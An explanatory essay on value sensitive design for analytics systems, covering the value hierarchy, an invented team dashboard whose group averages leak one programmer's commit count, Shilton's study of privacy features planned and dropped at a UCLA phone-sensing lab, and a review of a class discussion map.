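# Value-sensitive and ethics-based design of analytics systems: how development teams deliberate about privacy and fairness

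## How a stated value is meant to become a software feature

An analytics system is software that turns records of people's behaviour into summaries, scores, rankings or visualisations for someone to act on. Universities use such systems, for example, to read a course website's logs and show a tutor which students have stopped logging in. Educators call this learning analytics. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, use the field's standard definition, which covers measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners to understand and improve learning. People analytics applies the same techniques to employees and their work. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) describes a current example, a console that shows a company's administrators how much their teams use AI tools, what the use costs and which tasks it goes into.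 Such records can easily be turned into rankings. Amazon had a leaderboard of AI tokens, the small units of text in which providers meter use, and Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats it as a warning.

The person whose data the system analyses is the data subject. Usually somebody else is looking at the screen.

None of these systems has to collect new data. The course website already logs visits, and a code repository records who changed what because programmers need to know. But a team that only reads existing records can still raise privacy problems, according to the legal scholar Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*. A chart of the taxonomy lists surveillance and interrogation under information collection, and puts aggregation and secondary use under a separate heading, processing. Secondary use means using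 data for a purpose other than the one people gave it for. Aggregation means combining scattered facts, at which point, in Solove's words as quoted by Open Rights Group, "bits and pieces of data begin to form a portrait of a person". For example, a year of login times may show a tutor when a student sleeps, works a second job or falls ill, though a single login time reveals almost nothing.

In a case over the FBI's rap sheets, which compile a person's criminal record from many places, American courts recognised the compiling itself as a threat to privacy. Easier access alone can also threaten privacy. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, give the example of campaign contributions in the United States. These records were always public, but reading them used to require a trip to a civic building, which protected donors to some extent. When civic offices put the records online,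 the balance between transparency and privacy shifted, even though the records contained no new information.

Fairness comes in because scores compare people. A count of code changes treats two programmers alike only if a change means the same thing for both, and a programmer who spends the week reviewing colleagues' work leaves a thinner trail. Friedman and Hendry list three sources of systematic unfairness in computer systems: bias that society already had, bias from technical choices, and bias that emerges once people use the thing. Old records can carry all three into a new ranking. (Statisticians have several measures of fairness, which do not always agree.)

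### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design so that designers would consider such questions while they can still change the product. She and the psychologist Peter Kahn published a first paper, on human agency and responsible computing, in 1992, and the name followed in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 the two joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and set up a laboratory for the method. By then, computers had spread from universities and large firms into ordinary homes. Philosophers, sociologists and participatory designers were already studying the effects on people, but according to Friedman and Hendry, none of them had addressed the engineering question of how to account for human values in design across such a wide range of uses.

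In this method, a value is something people consider important in life, with a focus on ethics. The definition is deliberately broad, and critics have found it too broad. In *Design for values* (2024), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, argues that discrimination does not become valuable just because some people think it important to treat others differently by race or gender. He therefore wants teams to examine the values people express before designing for them.

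*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, divides the method into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In 1999 Friedman, with the computer scientist Edward Felten and others, began the first project to make full use of all three. Americans were worried about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors, and the researchers wanted web browsers to obtain informed consent.

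In their conceptual investigation, they defined "informed" as requiring disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" as requiring voluntariness, competence and agreement. Conceptual work also identifies who has a stake in a technology and which values it touches. In the technical investigation, the team examined how well existing browsers met those criteria, then developed new mechanisms to meet them better. In the empirical investigation, the team evaluated the new mechanisms, and the results led the researchers to refine their concept of consent. Empirical work can use any social science method, from interviews to experiments, and can compare what people say with what they do. Teams may start with any of the three investigations, but Friedman and Hendry stress that each should change the others.

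Value sensitive design widens designers' earlier focus on users to include people who are affected by a system without using it. It calls users direct stakeholders and these other people indirect stakeholders. Doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders in a medical record system, while the patient may never use it but has the most to lose from an error. These terms describe roles, so one person can hold both. A police officer is a direct stakeholder in her patrol car's camera while on duty, and an indirect stakeholder when a colleague's car films her off duty.

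The most useful term in this vocabulary for analytics is "human data point", which Friedman and Hendry use for an indirect stakeholder whose data a system records but who cannot access them. Many data subjects fit this description. A team can therefore test its dashboard on every user and hear no complaint about privacy, because the people with the complaint are not users. Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, calls direct and indirect stakeholders difficult to enumerate, and Friedman and Hendry concede that no procedure guarantees a complete list.

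Once a team has several stakeholders, it will have value tensions, cases where serving one value undermines another. Friedman and Hendry describe a newspaper whose reporters liked to keep drafts private until they were ready, while the editors wanted to know how stories were progressing. A new computer system gave the editors access to the reporters' files without asking or telling them. When the reporters found out, some began hiding drafts in files with obscure names, so the editors lost some of the information they wanted from the system. Any system that monitors people carries this risk if they can change how they behave. Chen and Zhu describe a tension in learning analytics that can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Software that comments on students' academic writing may need more student data to comment accurately, but each addition reduces the students' privacy.

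Van de Poel lists four ways a team can handle a tension between values. It can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total. It can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. It can specify one of the values differently so that they no longer clash. Or it can invent a new solution. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells his example of successful invention, the Oosterschelde in the Dutch province of Zeeland. The original plan was a closed dam, which would have protected against floods but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected, engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

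A value may also be supported partly by policies outside the software. In one large software company, researchers designing a shared store of code and answers surveyed its future users about both technical features, such as anonymous posts, and management policies, such as counting contributions in performance reviews. The result included both. This gives analytics teams considerably more options, since a rule about who may act on a number can matter as much as the number itself. It also makes protection harder to verify, because a policy can lapse without any change to the code.

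Value sensitive design does not tell a team whose interests should take priority. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that they have no principled scheme for weighing an indirect stakeholder's harm against a direct stakeholder's benefit. They leave the final judgement to the designer, who may conclude that the team should build nothing.

Ethically aligned design starts from a list of principles for autonomous and intelligent systems, including transparency and accountability. IEEE, the international engineering association, drew up the list and published the first full edition in 2019, and researchers have since built working methods for software teams on it. A team that follows this approach has its principles before the project starts, whereas value sensitive design requires the team to find out what the people around a product care about. The two traditions have mixed. According to *Designing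 Value-Based Platforms* (2026), value sensitive design also led to an IEEE standard for value-based engineering.

### The value hierarchy

A team may decide that it cares about privacy and still not know what to program. Maocheia-Ricci and Law (2026), in *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies*, list the lack of a concrete procedure for translating values into design requirements as one of the method's pitfalls. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* cites a recent systematic review that found only two studies on this step.

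Van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy in 2013 to connect values to software features. It has three levels. The top level is a value, the most general statement of what is worth having. The middle level consists of norms, which state what respecting that value means in the setting at hand. The bottom level consists of design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build and check. A team can work down from a value, or start with an existing requirement and ask which norm or value it serves. Working upward suits existing software, although sometimes nobody remembers why a requirement was included.

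*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes a lecture in which Van de Poel used his stock example, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The hierarchy takes the product as given, in this case a battery cage whose minimum floor area per hen is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper. A member of the audience asked whether someone who cared about animal welfare should be designing such a cage at all. Van de Poel answered that the question matters morally but that his approach does not cover it.

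The institute's report adds the criticism that the three levels leave out the choice of what the value means. Van de Poel's own later chapter shows how much the design depends on that choice. Privacy can mean secrecy, so that others do not know the information, or control, so that people decide what they share, with whom and for what purpose. It can also mean contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term for information flowing in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, as when a patient's data reach the doctor and not the employer. For a health app, secrecy leads to collecting as little data as possible and deleting it after a while. Control leads to an interface where users set and revise their choices, with a database to keep track of them. Contextual integrity leads to rules about which data may flow where, which the team has to establish before it builds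 the app.

### An invented example: the team dashboard

The following case is invented. A software company wants a dashboard that shows managers how active its programming teams are. The dashboard counts commits, the saved changes that programmers add to the shared code. Its developers understand privacy as secrecy towards managers, and they write down a chain:

- Value: privacy.
- Norm: managers cannot learn one employee's activity.
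- Requirement: the dashboard shows averages only for groups of five or more.

A developer builds the feature and tests it by asking for a group of four. The dashboard refuses. The requirement holds.

Now a manager opens the page of a six-person team and reads an average of 12 commits for the week. She sets a filter for the head office, which removes the one programmer who works elsewhere. The remaining five average 11. Both groups have at least five members, so the dashboard shows both figures. But six people averaging 12 made 72 commits between them, and five people averaging 11 made 55, so the sixth person made

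6 × 12 − 5 × 11 = 72 − 55 = 17.

The manager has learned one employee's exact activity from a feature that met its requirement. A minimum group size of six would have prevented this by hiding the second average, but raising the minimum only moves the problem to larger teams. In general, if *n* people average *a* and the *n* − 1 who remain after a filter average *b*, the missing person's figure is *na* − (*n* − 1)*b*. With exact averages, this works for fifty-one people as well as for six. Rounding to whole numbers helps a little, because the sixth programmer's count could then be anything from 12 to 21, but that whole range is still above the colleagues' average. Rounding to one decimal place gives 17 again, because commit counts are whole numbers. When a group of five averages zero, the manager can tell without any subtraction that none of them made any commits.

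Refusing any view that differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people also fails. Suppose a department of eleven has two teams of five and one person who belongs to neither. Each team differs from the whole department by six people, so the dashboard shows all three averages, and the manager can work out the eleventh person's value by subtracting both teams' totals from the department's. The developers could prevent this by fixing non-overlapping groups in advance and removing the filter, but managers could no longer compare offices, and they may have wanted the dashboard for that purpose. The developers then face a value tension that their chain from value to feature had not shown.

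Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, help explain why this kind of failure is so easy to miss. They model a norm as a condition that conduct either meets or violates, and a value as an objective that conduct promotes or undermines to some degree. The dashboard's five-member check could only pass or fail, and it kept passing while the programmer outside the head office had very little privacy left. Sileno and Zurek note that norms may fail to promote the values they exist to serve, so somebody has to keep assessing the norms as well as compliance with them. In the dashboard, the norm was sound but the requirement did not secure it, a fault that an automated test of the requirement cannot detect.

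Van de Poel's remedy is to test the prototype against the value, including under uses the designers did not intend. The dashboard team could do this easily by giving a colleague an hour to try to find out how many commits one named person made.

### Where the chain can break

Most software teams today write their requirements bit by bit. In the older "waterfall" style, a team specified the whole product before building it, which left an obvious stage for ethical analysis. The information systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann fitted parts of value sensitive design into that model. In agile development, a team repeatedly builds a small working piece, shows it to people, and revises the plan. The plan is called the backlog, an ordered list of remaining work. Each round is a sprint, a fixed period of usually one to four weeks in which developers build items from near the top of the list. Developers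 therefore spend no time on an ethical concern unless it becomes a backlog item, and even then it competes in every sprint with features that customers are asking for.

So a value can be lost at four points as it is turned into a software feature. This list of failures is meant for comparing cases, and its ordering does not come from any of the works above.

1. Nobody raises the value. The dashboard's developers discuss loading times and chart colours, and privacy does not come up.
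2. Somebody raises it, but no requirement follows. The minutes record that the team takes privacy seriously, and the backlog stays as it was.
3. The team writes the requirement and does not build it. The minimum group size sits in the backlog below the export button until the product launches without it.
4. The team builds the feature and the feature does not protect the value, as with the 17 commits.

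Researchers have to look for these failures in different ways. The first leaves no document, so a researcher has to sit in on the meetings, or ask the developers afterwards and trust their memory. A researcher can find the second by comparing a team's minutes with its backlog, and the third by comparing the backlog with the running software. Finding the fourth requires trying to defeat the feature, because it will look like a success in the documents. The failures also need different remedies. A workshop on values might get privacy onto the agenda of a team that had never thought about it, but it would not have caught the subtraction.

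## A phone-sensing laboratory: privacy features planned, built and dropped

Some of these failures don't appear in a team's documents, so the closest accounts come from researchers who work inside a team. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) describes one such team, at the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS), a research laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The laboratory hired Shilton in 2007, while she was a doctoral student, to deal with privacy in its software. She watched the team build some privacy features and abandon others it had agreed on, and recorded the reasons people gave.

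About thirty people at UCLA worked on what CENS called participatory sensing, in which volunteers use ordinary mobile phones to record data about themselves and their surroundings. One of their systems, the Personal Environmental Impact Report (PEIR), logged a volunteer's location every thirty seconds. It inferred from this log when the person was walking, cycling or driving, and added air quality and weather data to estimate the person's carbon footprint and exposure to pollution. Biketastic put cyclists' routes on a public website and used the phone's motion sensor and microphone to show how rough and noisy each route was. AndWellness prompted people during the day with questions about topics such as sleep, stress and eating, then mapped the answers so that users could look for patterns with a doctor or therapist.

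Phones sent all this to the laboratory's servers, which did the calculations and returned maps and charts. Volunteers could see their own results, which many data subjects cannot, but the laboratory held the records. When CENS presented the idea to an environmental justice group in East Los Angeles in 2008, the teenagers there answered "No way". Once they realised the phones would track their location, they were convinced the police would demand the data.

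The team at CENS already knew from experience that privacy was an issue, but had difficulty turning that awareness into software. In an early test, a volunteer walked into a locker room with a phone around his neck that was taking pictures automatically, and developers had to find the pictures in the database and delete them by hand.

### An observer with a job to do

Shilton recorded most of her observations between September 2008 and September 2010, in weekly design meetings and at a desk among the developers. Her observations cover more than 500 hours of contact. She also interviewed all thirty members of the team for about an hour each and analysed 25 papers they had published, nine of which had a section on privacy.

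While Shilton studied the laboratory, an ethics education grant was paying her to change what she was observing. She raised privacy in meetings, drafted data policies and wrote papers with the engineers. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010), written during the study, lists four signs that such an intervention has worked: the advocate becomes a member of the team, the team's conversations change, developers start to find values useful in their work, and the technology itself changes, which is the only one of the four that makes data subjects safer.

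She concentrated on four values that she thought would counter surveillance. *Ethical Issues in Participatory Sensing* (Shilton and Estrin, 2012) defines privacy as control over personal information, consent as informed permission, and equity as fair treatment of people. The fourth value, social forgetting, means deliberately discarding information about people to give them a clean slate.

### What got the developers talking

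Her first interviews went badly. When she asked developers who was in charge of the personal data in their projects, one graduate student replied, "Might I ask why this is important?" She came to see that the students were thinking about the system that moved the data, because that was what they were researching. When she asked instead where the data were stored and who had access, a few gave precise answers, but others still did not know.

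This led her to look for practices that made the developers notice the data. She calls these practices values levers. They open discussions of values and help the team agree on those values as design criteria.

The clearest example is internal testing, in which CENS developers tried out one another's software, mainly to find bugs. A doctoral student whom Shilton calls L. once showed the team a map of her recent movements, and the erratic line revealed that she had been cutting through parking lots and gas stations to get past rush-hour traffic. She took the map off the screen at once, but her colleagues teased her about her driving for weeks. Another time she ran a colleague's tracking program over a weekend, and on Monday the colleague teased her for never leaving the house. L. later traced some of her interest in privacy to that weekend, and became the lead developer of the laboratory's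 privacy software.

Testing takes few resources and no training in ethics, but its effect can wear off. A staff member who was shocked to see her home and workplace on a shared map said that after more tests it was "no big deal", so it is probably best to ask testers about privacy on the first day. Sharing data with colleagues is also less worrying than sharing it with outsiders. L. felt safe because her colleagues wanted the traces only for research, but said she would be scared if a company owned the data.

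Statisticians attended the weekly meetings as full members of the team and kept asking what the data could support. When a doctoral student known as T. was deciding how to map what volunteers had recorded, the professor who led the statistical work worried about "encouraging people to chase noise". Shilton counts interdisciplinary work as a values lever because discussions of data led to discussions of who could see and share them. But most of the exchanges she quotes are about accuracy, so the evidence for this lever is weaker than the evidence for testing.

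The computer scientists were more willing to work on privacy when it looked like a problem worth solving. L. had associated it with security protocols, which did not interest her. Then she learned that "privacy could mean that the user has control over the data", which gave her something new to build. The laboratory's director agreed that privacy was a good source of research problems, and admitted to feeling "a little opportunistic" about it. Shilton calls this designing around constraints. It favours intellectually interesting protections over less interesting ones, such as deleting old records.

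In the focus groups for Biketastic, very few cyclists mentioned privacy, although the system would record their homes, their workplaces and the routes between them. Some developers concluded that users did not care. Shilton and Anderson, in *Blended, not Bossy*, point out that the prototypes concentrated on the interface. The cyclists did not see how the laboratory would store their routes, or how easily someone could share, steal or sell them, so their silence is weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

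In the focus groups for AndWellness, HIV-positive participants at AIDS Project Los Angeles considered whether they would report sexual behaviour and illegal drug use by phone. The risk was obvious to them, and one knew of someone who had got into trouble with the police for texting about methamphetamine. Some would answer if researchers paid them, if a password protected the answers, or once they knew what the study was for. The researcher who attended for the development team was moved and left with a list of specific worries to design for. But the group leader kept restating the research purpose until people who had refused became willing, so one could also say the team was talking users out of some of the limits it was learning about.

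### Leaders, forms and money

The laboratory's leaders disagreed about privacy. The statistics professor recalled an art school project in which students had a janitor carry a GPS device for about a week, and he was upset that they had picked people who could hardly refuse. Another leader called privacy "an illusion". He recorded water use and 24 channels of electricity use in his own home, and said that anyone could tell from the data when his daughter was showering. He still did not want the utility company to own the water data.

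The leaders' influence on their students is hard to judge. Shilton had seen advisers change the direction of projects, but most of the students she interviewed said they made their own decisions. In one meeting, T. said the pressure he felt came from the university and the funding agency, while the director, who supervised him, listened in disbelief.

The leaders' most concrete step was to require anyone planning to collect personal data to complete an online form, the Human Activity Data Collection Worksheet. Developers had to state whom they would study, what kinds of data they would collect, how they would store and reuse the data, and whether the pilot would include privacy measures. They also had to provide a draft consent form. According to Shilton, students could not get phones for a study until they had been through this review. This was a good point to raise ethical questions, because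 developers had to answer them to get something they wanted.

The worksheet is a simple deliberation record, a document in which a team records an ethical question, its decision and the reasons for it. Its weakness is that developers fill it in before they write the software, so a student could honestly promise to delete the data after six months and then never program the deletion. Shilton drew on field notes, interviews and publications, and she does not compare completed worksheets with the finished systems. The director was very pleased with the form, but was judging the procedure rather than what the software did.

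The worksheet also suffered because it resembled other paperwork. The same staff member handled the worksheet and dealt with UCLA's Institutional Review Board, which reviews the ethics of research on people and which developers disliked. T. scorned the board because it had approved what he considered the most invasive project possible and had objected only that some forms were not in a locked cabinet. He and others left much of the writing to the staff member.

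Shilton attributes the board's weak influence almost entirely to its position outside the team. But T. complained that the reviewers didn't understand his system, and said he would have put more effort into the application if they had. This suggests that reviewers' technical competence matters at least as much as their closeness to the team, and Shilton also recommends adding engineers and statisticians to such boards.

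The last influence she identified was funding. AndWellness had funding, a large team and formal weekly meetings, which leaders often attended and where values came up regularly. Biketastic had no outside funding and only two or three developers, who settled things by email or on the spot, and fewer ethical concerns came up. But AndWellness also collected far more sensitive data, which could account for much of the difference. Funding also didn't guarantee privacy protection, as the first version of AndWellness would show.

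### From a definition to four principles

Shilton worked with three of the laboratory's leaders and a law professor on a definition of privacy that the team could turn into features. They defined privacy as a process in which people keep deciding what to share and what to withhold, and called their approach participatory privacy regulation. A person might tell a friend something she would keep from her boss, and might change her mind a year later, so a single consent form or an on/off switch would not be enough. In Van de Poel's terms, this is privacy as control, with some attention to context.

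Over several papers, the group worked out four principles:

- **Local control:** participants keep their raw data, decide who receives which part, and can withdraw that permission.
- **Legibility:** the system shows people what their data reveal, who has looked at them, and how long they will remain accessible.
- **Long-term engagement:** people can go on making these decisions from the moment of collection until the data are deleted.
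- **Parsimony:** the system collects only what its stated purpose requires.

These correspond roughly to the norms in a value hierarchy, so an engineer could not yet build or test any of them.

Parsimony means having less data, whereas local control, legibility and long-term engagement give people choices about data that already exist, and so create work that a computer scientist can publish. A team that defines privacy as control can therefore make real progress on it while its databases keep growing. Shilton reports that parsimony and forgetting met the most technical resistance at CENS, partly because developers and their clients hoped that more data would reveal correlations nobody had thought to look for.

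The principles also have a gap, which T. noticed in his own project. Volunteers were photographing waste on campus, and he remarked that this was surveillance for UCLA's maintenance workers, though not "evil surveillance", because the pictures could show whether they were doing their jobs. Local control would let a volunteer withhold a photograph of an overflowing bin, but it would give no say to the workers responsible for emptying it, who were indirect stakeholders.

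### A table nobody used

Early in her time at CENS, Shilton tried to write the technical requirements herself. She drew up a table that divided the handling of personal data into seven stages: capture, storage, processing, sharing, republishing, retention and reuse. For each stage, it listed a decision a participant might make, the action she would take, and what the system would need to allow it. In one row, a participant decides that her data should disappear when the project ends. She sets a retention period on the screen, and the system deletes the data when the period expires.

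This closely matches what a value hierarchy requires, but as far as Shilton knows, nobody ever referred to it during design. She suggests that it may have been too linear or too text-heavy, or that she did not promote it properly. She also says she did not yet have the right language or understand how the team designed its systems.

Another reason may be that the rows describe what a system in general should do, without naming a particular system, developer or date. The requirement that the interface let people delete data at any level of detail, for example, applied to every project at CENS, so it was no one's immediate task.

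### A vault that engineers wanted to build

The Personal Data Vault began with an objection to the laboratory's own design, which sent data straight from a volunteer's phone to whoever ran the application, in this case CENS. The people working on privacy thought volunteers should see the data first, so they proposed putting protected online storage between the phone and the application. Each volunteer would control a vault, review the data there, and release selected parts to an application. PEIR, for instance, might receive a person's weekday commute but nothing about her evenings.

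L. took responsibility for the vault and made its privacy filters the subject of her doctoral dissertation. Other students and staff worked on parts of the vault. Shilton could not write the code, but engineers now needed answers from her, and their questions exposed problems that the table had not covered.

One problem was determining when the vault should release data. On a call with teams building similar vaults at other universities, a researcher from Rutgers argued that permission should depend on the purpose of the request rather than the requester's identity. The group discussed an existing standard for managing identity but did not address how to track purpose, probably because software can verify a login more easily than an intention. However, a vault that checks only identity cannot prevent secondary use, in which an approved recipient uses the data for another purpose.

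Another conversation concerned rules for blurring data. A laboratory at MIT was developing a language in which users could write sharing rules, and one of the CENS leaders asked whether it could reduce the precision of a location, add noise or send fake data. The MIT team replied that it could not do so directly. CENS would have to supply the fake locations itself, along with the rules for when to use them. (Fake data have a cost too. Shilton and Estrin point out that they protect privacy at the expense of accuracy, which matters in a system meant to measure something.)

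The plan included a legibility tool that would show people what others could infer from the data they had shared. L. wrote to Shilton that she could not think of good examples of its use, and Shilton replied with one. A woman shares her commuting routes between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. with PEIR. In AndWellness, she shares her survey answers and the place where she gave each one, but not her routes. If the two applications combined their records, someone could infer journeys outside her commute that she had never agreed to share. The tool would warn her, and she could then limit the survey locations to working hours as well.

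The invented team dashboard had the same weakness, but its developers had not considered that someone might combine two permitted figures. L. had to program the warning, so she asked Shilton what it was for, and together they found the combination before anyone's data were at risk. L. called the example "a good start" and proposed finding more examples to turn into a general method.

It is unclear how much the vault ever protected anyone. In 2010 Shilton expected several CENS projects to use it. Her dissertation, a year later, describes it in one place as a prototype still under development and in another as a feature incorporated into multiple projects. An AndWellness developer told her that it had "vanished basically" from that project, and that the phones were sending data directly to the database. This account deserves more weight than the dissertation's general statement that projects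 had adopted the vault, because it is specific and comes from someone who worked on the project. The director said that the vault needed three people and was "underpowered", and compared the project to a bicycle, which falls over if you ride it too slowly. The vault certainly produced research papers.

### What counted as a working system

The first version of AndWellness, a system meant to hold people's answers about their health, lacked full authentication as well as the vault. Full authentication checks that people are who they claim to be before letting them in. The developers put it off until the second prototype, saying that it needed a lot of background work and that they had not had time before the first release.

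The PEIR team dropped its deletion plan in a similar way. The team agreed early on to keep raw location data for only six months. Then staff left, paper deadlines approached, and everyone rushed to get the system running for a national technology exhibition. One of the leaders wrote to the students, "We should discuss a data retention plan at a later date." They never implemented one. In another project, a staff member told Shilton that the team had "formulated strategies that we are going to implement later", including deleting data that were no longer needed and removing the first mile of each route so that nobody could find the rider's house.

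The six-month and one-mile requirements were both specific enough to program. They failed at the third of the four points listed earlier, because the team wrote them but did not build them.

Backups also made it harder to delete data. When a researcher explained that AndWellness would let each study set its own retention period, the statistics professor asked about backups. He said that if a court wanted somebody's data tomorrow, wiping the main copy today would not help while a backup still existed. The researcher thought the backups overwrote themselves after a month or so. Data that a study promised to delete after thirty days could therefore last about sixty, and participants would have no way of knowing.

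Legibility failed because it depends on good charts and screens, and CENS did not have the designers to make them. The director described the laboratory's work on visualisation as "completely arbitrary and unaddressed". The students would have welcomed help. When a professional interface designer came to speak at a meeting, T., who was usually reluctant in meetings, called it the most useful one the group had ever had.

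Shilton asked graduate students why features for collecting data were built so much sooner than features for limiting, restricting or deleting them. The students explained that they were trying to produce a "functional" prototype. In practice, this meant software that captured personal data, but not necessarily software that protected or deleted them. PEIR could not work without recording locations, but it could work while keeping them forever, so deletion could be treated as a later improvement.

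Privacy features could be dropped without anyone deciding against privacy. The team used a loose version of agile development and drew its requirements from leaders' suggestions, students' intuitions and colleagues' advice. It had no agreed list of what a finished system had to do, so it put the needs of the next demonstration first. This put privacy features at a disadvantage, because a visitor looking at a map of someone's commute at a technology exhibition cannot see that the database will delete it after six months.

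The developers had reasons for not worrying about privacy. L. herself found some of the precautions excessive because she thought a university laboratory would not exploit anybody's data. An undergraduate said that privacy "really should be in the philosophy department", though he also thought that people deserved respect. A staff member saw no point in worrying about abuses that nobody had imagined. They all judged the risk by their own intentions, whereas the teenagers in East Los Angeles had been thinking about what the police might do with the same records.

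The team did build some protections. A graduate student who studied battery life collected his data anonymously, so he could not track individual phones. In 2011, after news that Apple had been storing unencrypted location data on iPhones, he proudly told the team that they removed old and passing records from their own comparable file. Both features were small parts of code that somebody was already writing, and neither had to wait for another team or a second prototype.

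### The specialist in the room

The developers liked having Shilton there, but some of their reasons are a problem for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. A postdoctoral researcher said it was a "relief that we don't have to think about it". L. explained that a social scientist defined what the system should support, and "I just need to build the system based on those." She added that people could not really complain about a decision once a social scientist had made it. When Shilton asked developers how they had dealt with privacy in their own designs, they tended to refer to her projects. Shilton concludes that she increased discussion and also helped move responsibility for the decisions away from the engineers.

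The postdoctoral researcher also said that engineers without an expert "just hack solutions together". A poor privacy feature built by people who feel responsible is not obviously better than a good one built to someone else's specification. L. did much more than follow instructions, as her questions about the inference tool show. Shilton also heard of CENS members pressing an outside speaker on whether his system really protected privacy, and what he meant by "privacy", until he struggled to answer. The specialist seems to have helped most where an engineer had to build something with her. The deletion plans lapsed elsewhere, where people could assume that privacy was being handled.

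A specialist who joins a team may also start to think like its members. Shilton describes suggesting that a health project track people's location continuously rather than only at selected moments, against her own principle of parsimony. She thinks such compromises helped her by showing the developers that she was not rigid. She also recommends that advocates answer to somebody outside the laboratory, as she did to her dissertation committee, and suggests that they might serve fixed terms.

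Shilton and Anderson later compared this role with other arrangements, using two more engineering projects. They found that an advocate can translate between abstract values and technical choices and spot conflicts early, such as openness undermining security. They also warned that relying on one person's expertise may narrow the range of values a team considers, and they called the role expensive. Researchers disagree about whether a team needs an ethicist.

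Shilton's double role also affects the evidence. She named the four values for the team and then looked for them in what the team said. She compares the result to a Möbius strip, a loop with only one side. Her interviewees knew what she cared about and, as she acknowledges, could hardly criticise her work to her face. Two of the people she studied sat on her dissertation committee. She left out the papers on which she was first author and asked another student to check her coding of three interviews, but neither step could separate her influence from the team's own views.

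CENS was also an unusually favourable place for this work, because its leaders had worried about privacy before Shilton arrived and already employed people from other fields. Shilton accepts that her data cannot prove that values levers cause a team to consider values, but she still calls them necessary conditions for what happened at CENS. A study of one laboratory, with no comparison, cannot establish that either. Her reports of failure are more trustworthy, because she had worked on the vault and helped draft the retention policies, and so had reason to want them to succeed. The laboratory kept the data even though it had sympathetic leaders, a paid specialist and a written deadline for deletion.

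On one of the later projects, to design an alternative to the current Internet Protocol, she changed the order of her work. According to Shilton and Anderson, she first analysed the team's publications and grant documents to identify the values its members already expressed, then began to intervene.

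## A class discussion map and a Wikipedia recommender

At CENS, privacy came up largely because the laboratory had hired Shilton to raise it. Teams without such a person can use value sensitive design, in which they list the stakeholders, find out what each group values, and change the design accordingly. Chen and Zhu describe two attempts to apply this method to systems that analyse online activity. In one, they carried out a desk review of an existing map of class discussions. In the other, Zhu and three other researchers built a tool for recruiting Wikipedia editors and ran it for six months.

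### A map of who talks to whom

Yellowdig is a discussion platform for university courses. Much as on Facebook, students post text, links or pictures to a news feed, and classmates like the posts or comment on them. In 2016, instructors and IT staff at Northwestern University built a prototype that turns a class's discussion into a picture, according to Inside Higher Ed (2016). The problems described below arose even though the team held design workshops with students during development.

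The map is a network in which grey icons stand for students, blue squares for posts and green circles for comments. Lines join students to what they wrote. A post that contains a picture shows a thumbnail instead of plain blue. Clicking on an item highlights everything within two steps of it and displays its content at the top of the screen.

The software arranges all this with a force-directed layout, a standard method that treats each line as a spring. The springs pull connected items together, while all items push one another apart. Items with many lines settle near the middle and items with few drift outwards, so a student who rarely posts ends up at the edge, where the whole class can see it. Positions depend on connections, not on what students wrote. A student who posts a photograph of a queue outside a shop and gets nine comments will sit closer to the centre than one who posts a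 careful argument that nobody answers.

A post's square also grows with its connections. The photograph's existing comments therefore make it easier to notice, and may well bring it a tenth. Chen and Zhu fear that this could draw still more attention to the students in the middle and leave the quiet ones out of later discussions. Their prediction is plausible, but they had no data on how classes used the map.

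Instructors see a version with three filters that students do not get. They can search the network by student name, post tags, and named entities, such as companies, that text-mining software has recognised. In a business course, an instructor could see within seconds that half the class is discussing Uber and decide to cover it in the next lecture.

### Tensions found at a desk

Chen and Zhu began by listing stakeholders. They counted students and instructors as direct stakeholders, and added technical support staff, academic advisers and future classes, whose discussions an instructor might compare with the current class's. They also noticed that some students would refuse to use the tool, but kept them among the direct stakeholders. That seems wrong, because a student who never opens the map still appears on it and so is better described as a human data point than as a user.

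They then looked at which values the map's features support and which they put at risk. The map collects no new data, since everyone in the class could already read every post, but it lets them see with one click how much a classmate contributes, which used to take a lot of scrolling. This helps an instructor assess participation. It also reduces students' privacy and may push them to post more than they otherwise would, which Chen and Zhu count as a loss of autonomy.

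Their main proposal is to let each student hide their name from classmates. Another is to make the student icons unclickable, so that viewers can highlight posts and comments but not people. They accept that either change would make the map less useful.

Hiding the name would protect very little, because a classmate could click on a post, read its text, and find the same text in the news feed with the author's name attached. Someone who has posted nothing is safer, unless only one student has chosen to hide, in which case classmates could work out who it is from the class list. If a team built this feature and checked only that the name disappeared, the feature would fail in a similar way to the invented dashboard with its 17 commits.

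Neither proposal changes what the instructor sees, although the instructor gives the grades. Yellowdig builds in pressure to participate by awarding students points for posting and commenting and automatically passing the resulting grades to the university's course system.

The layout creates a different tension. Students at the edge may feel embarrassed in front of their classmates, but their position also helps an instructor spot someone who is about to drop out of the discussion. Chen and Zhu suggest changing the settings of the force-directed layout or replacing it, for instance with a circular one, which puts everybody on the same ring. This makes the network harder to interpret, and they recommend asking students how they perceive the alternatives. Since the tool already has a separate view for instructors, a team could also keep the force-directed layout there and show students the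 circular one. That would remove most of the conflict, but the team would have to maintain two layouts.

None of the proposals addresses the size of the squares or the thumbnails, although Chen and Zhu name both as sources of bias. Drawing every post the same size would probably be the easiest change.

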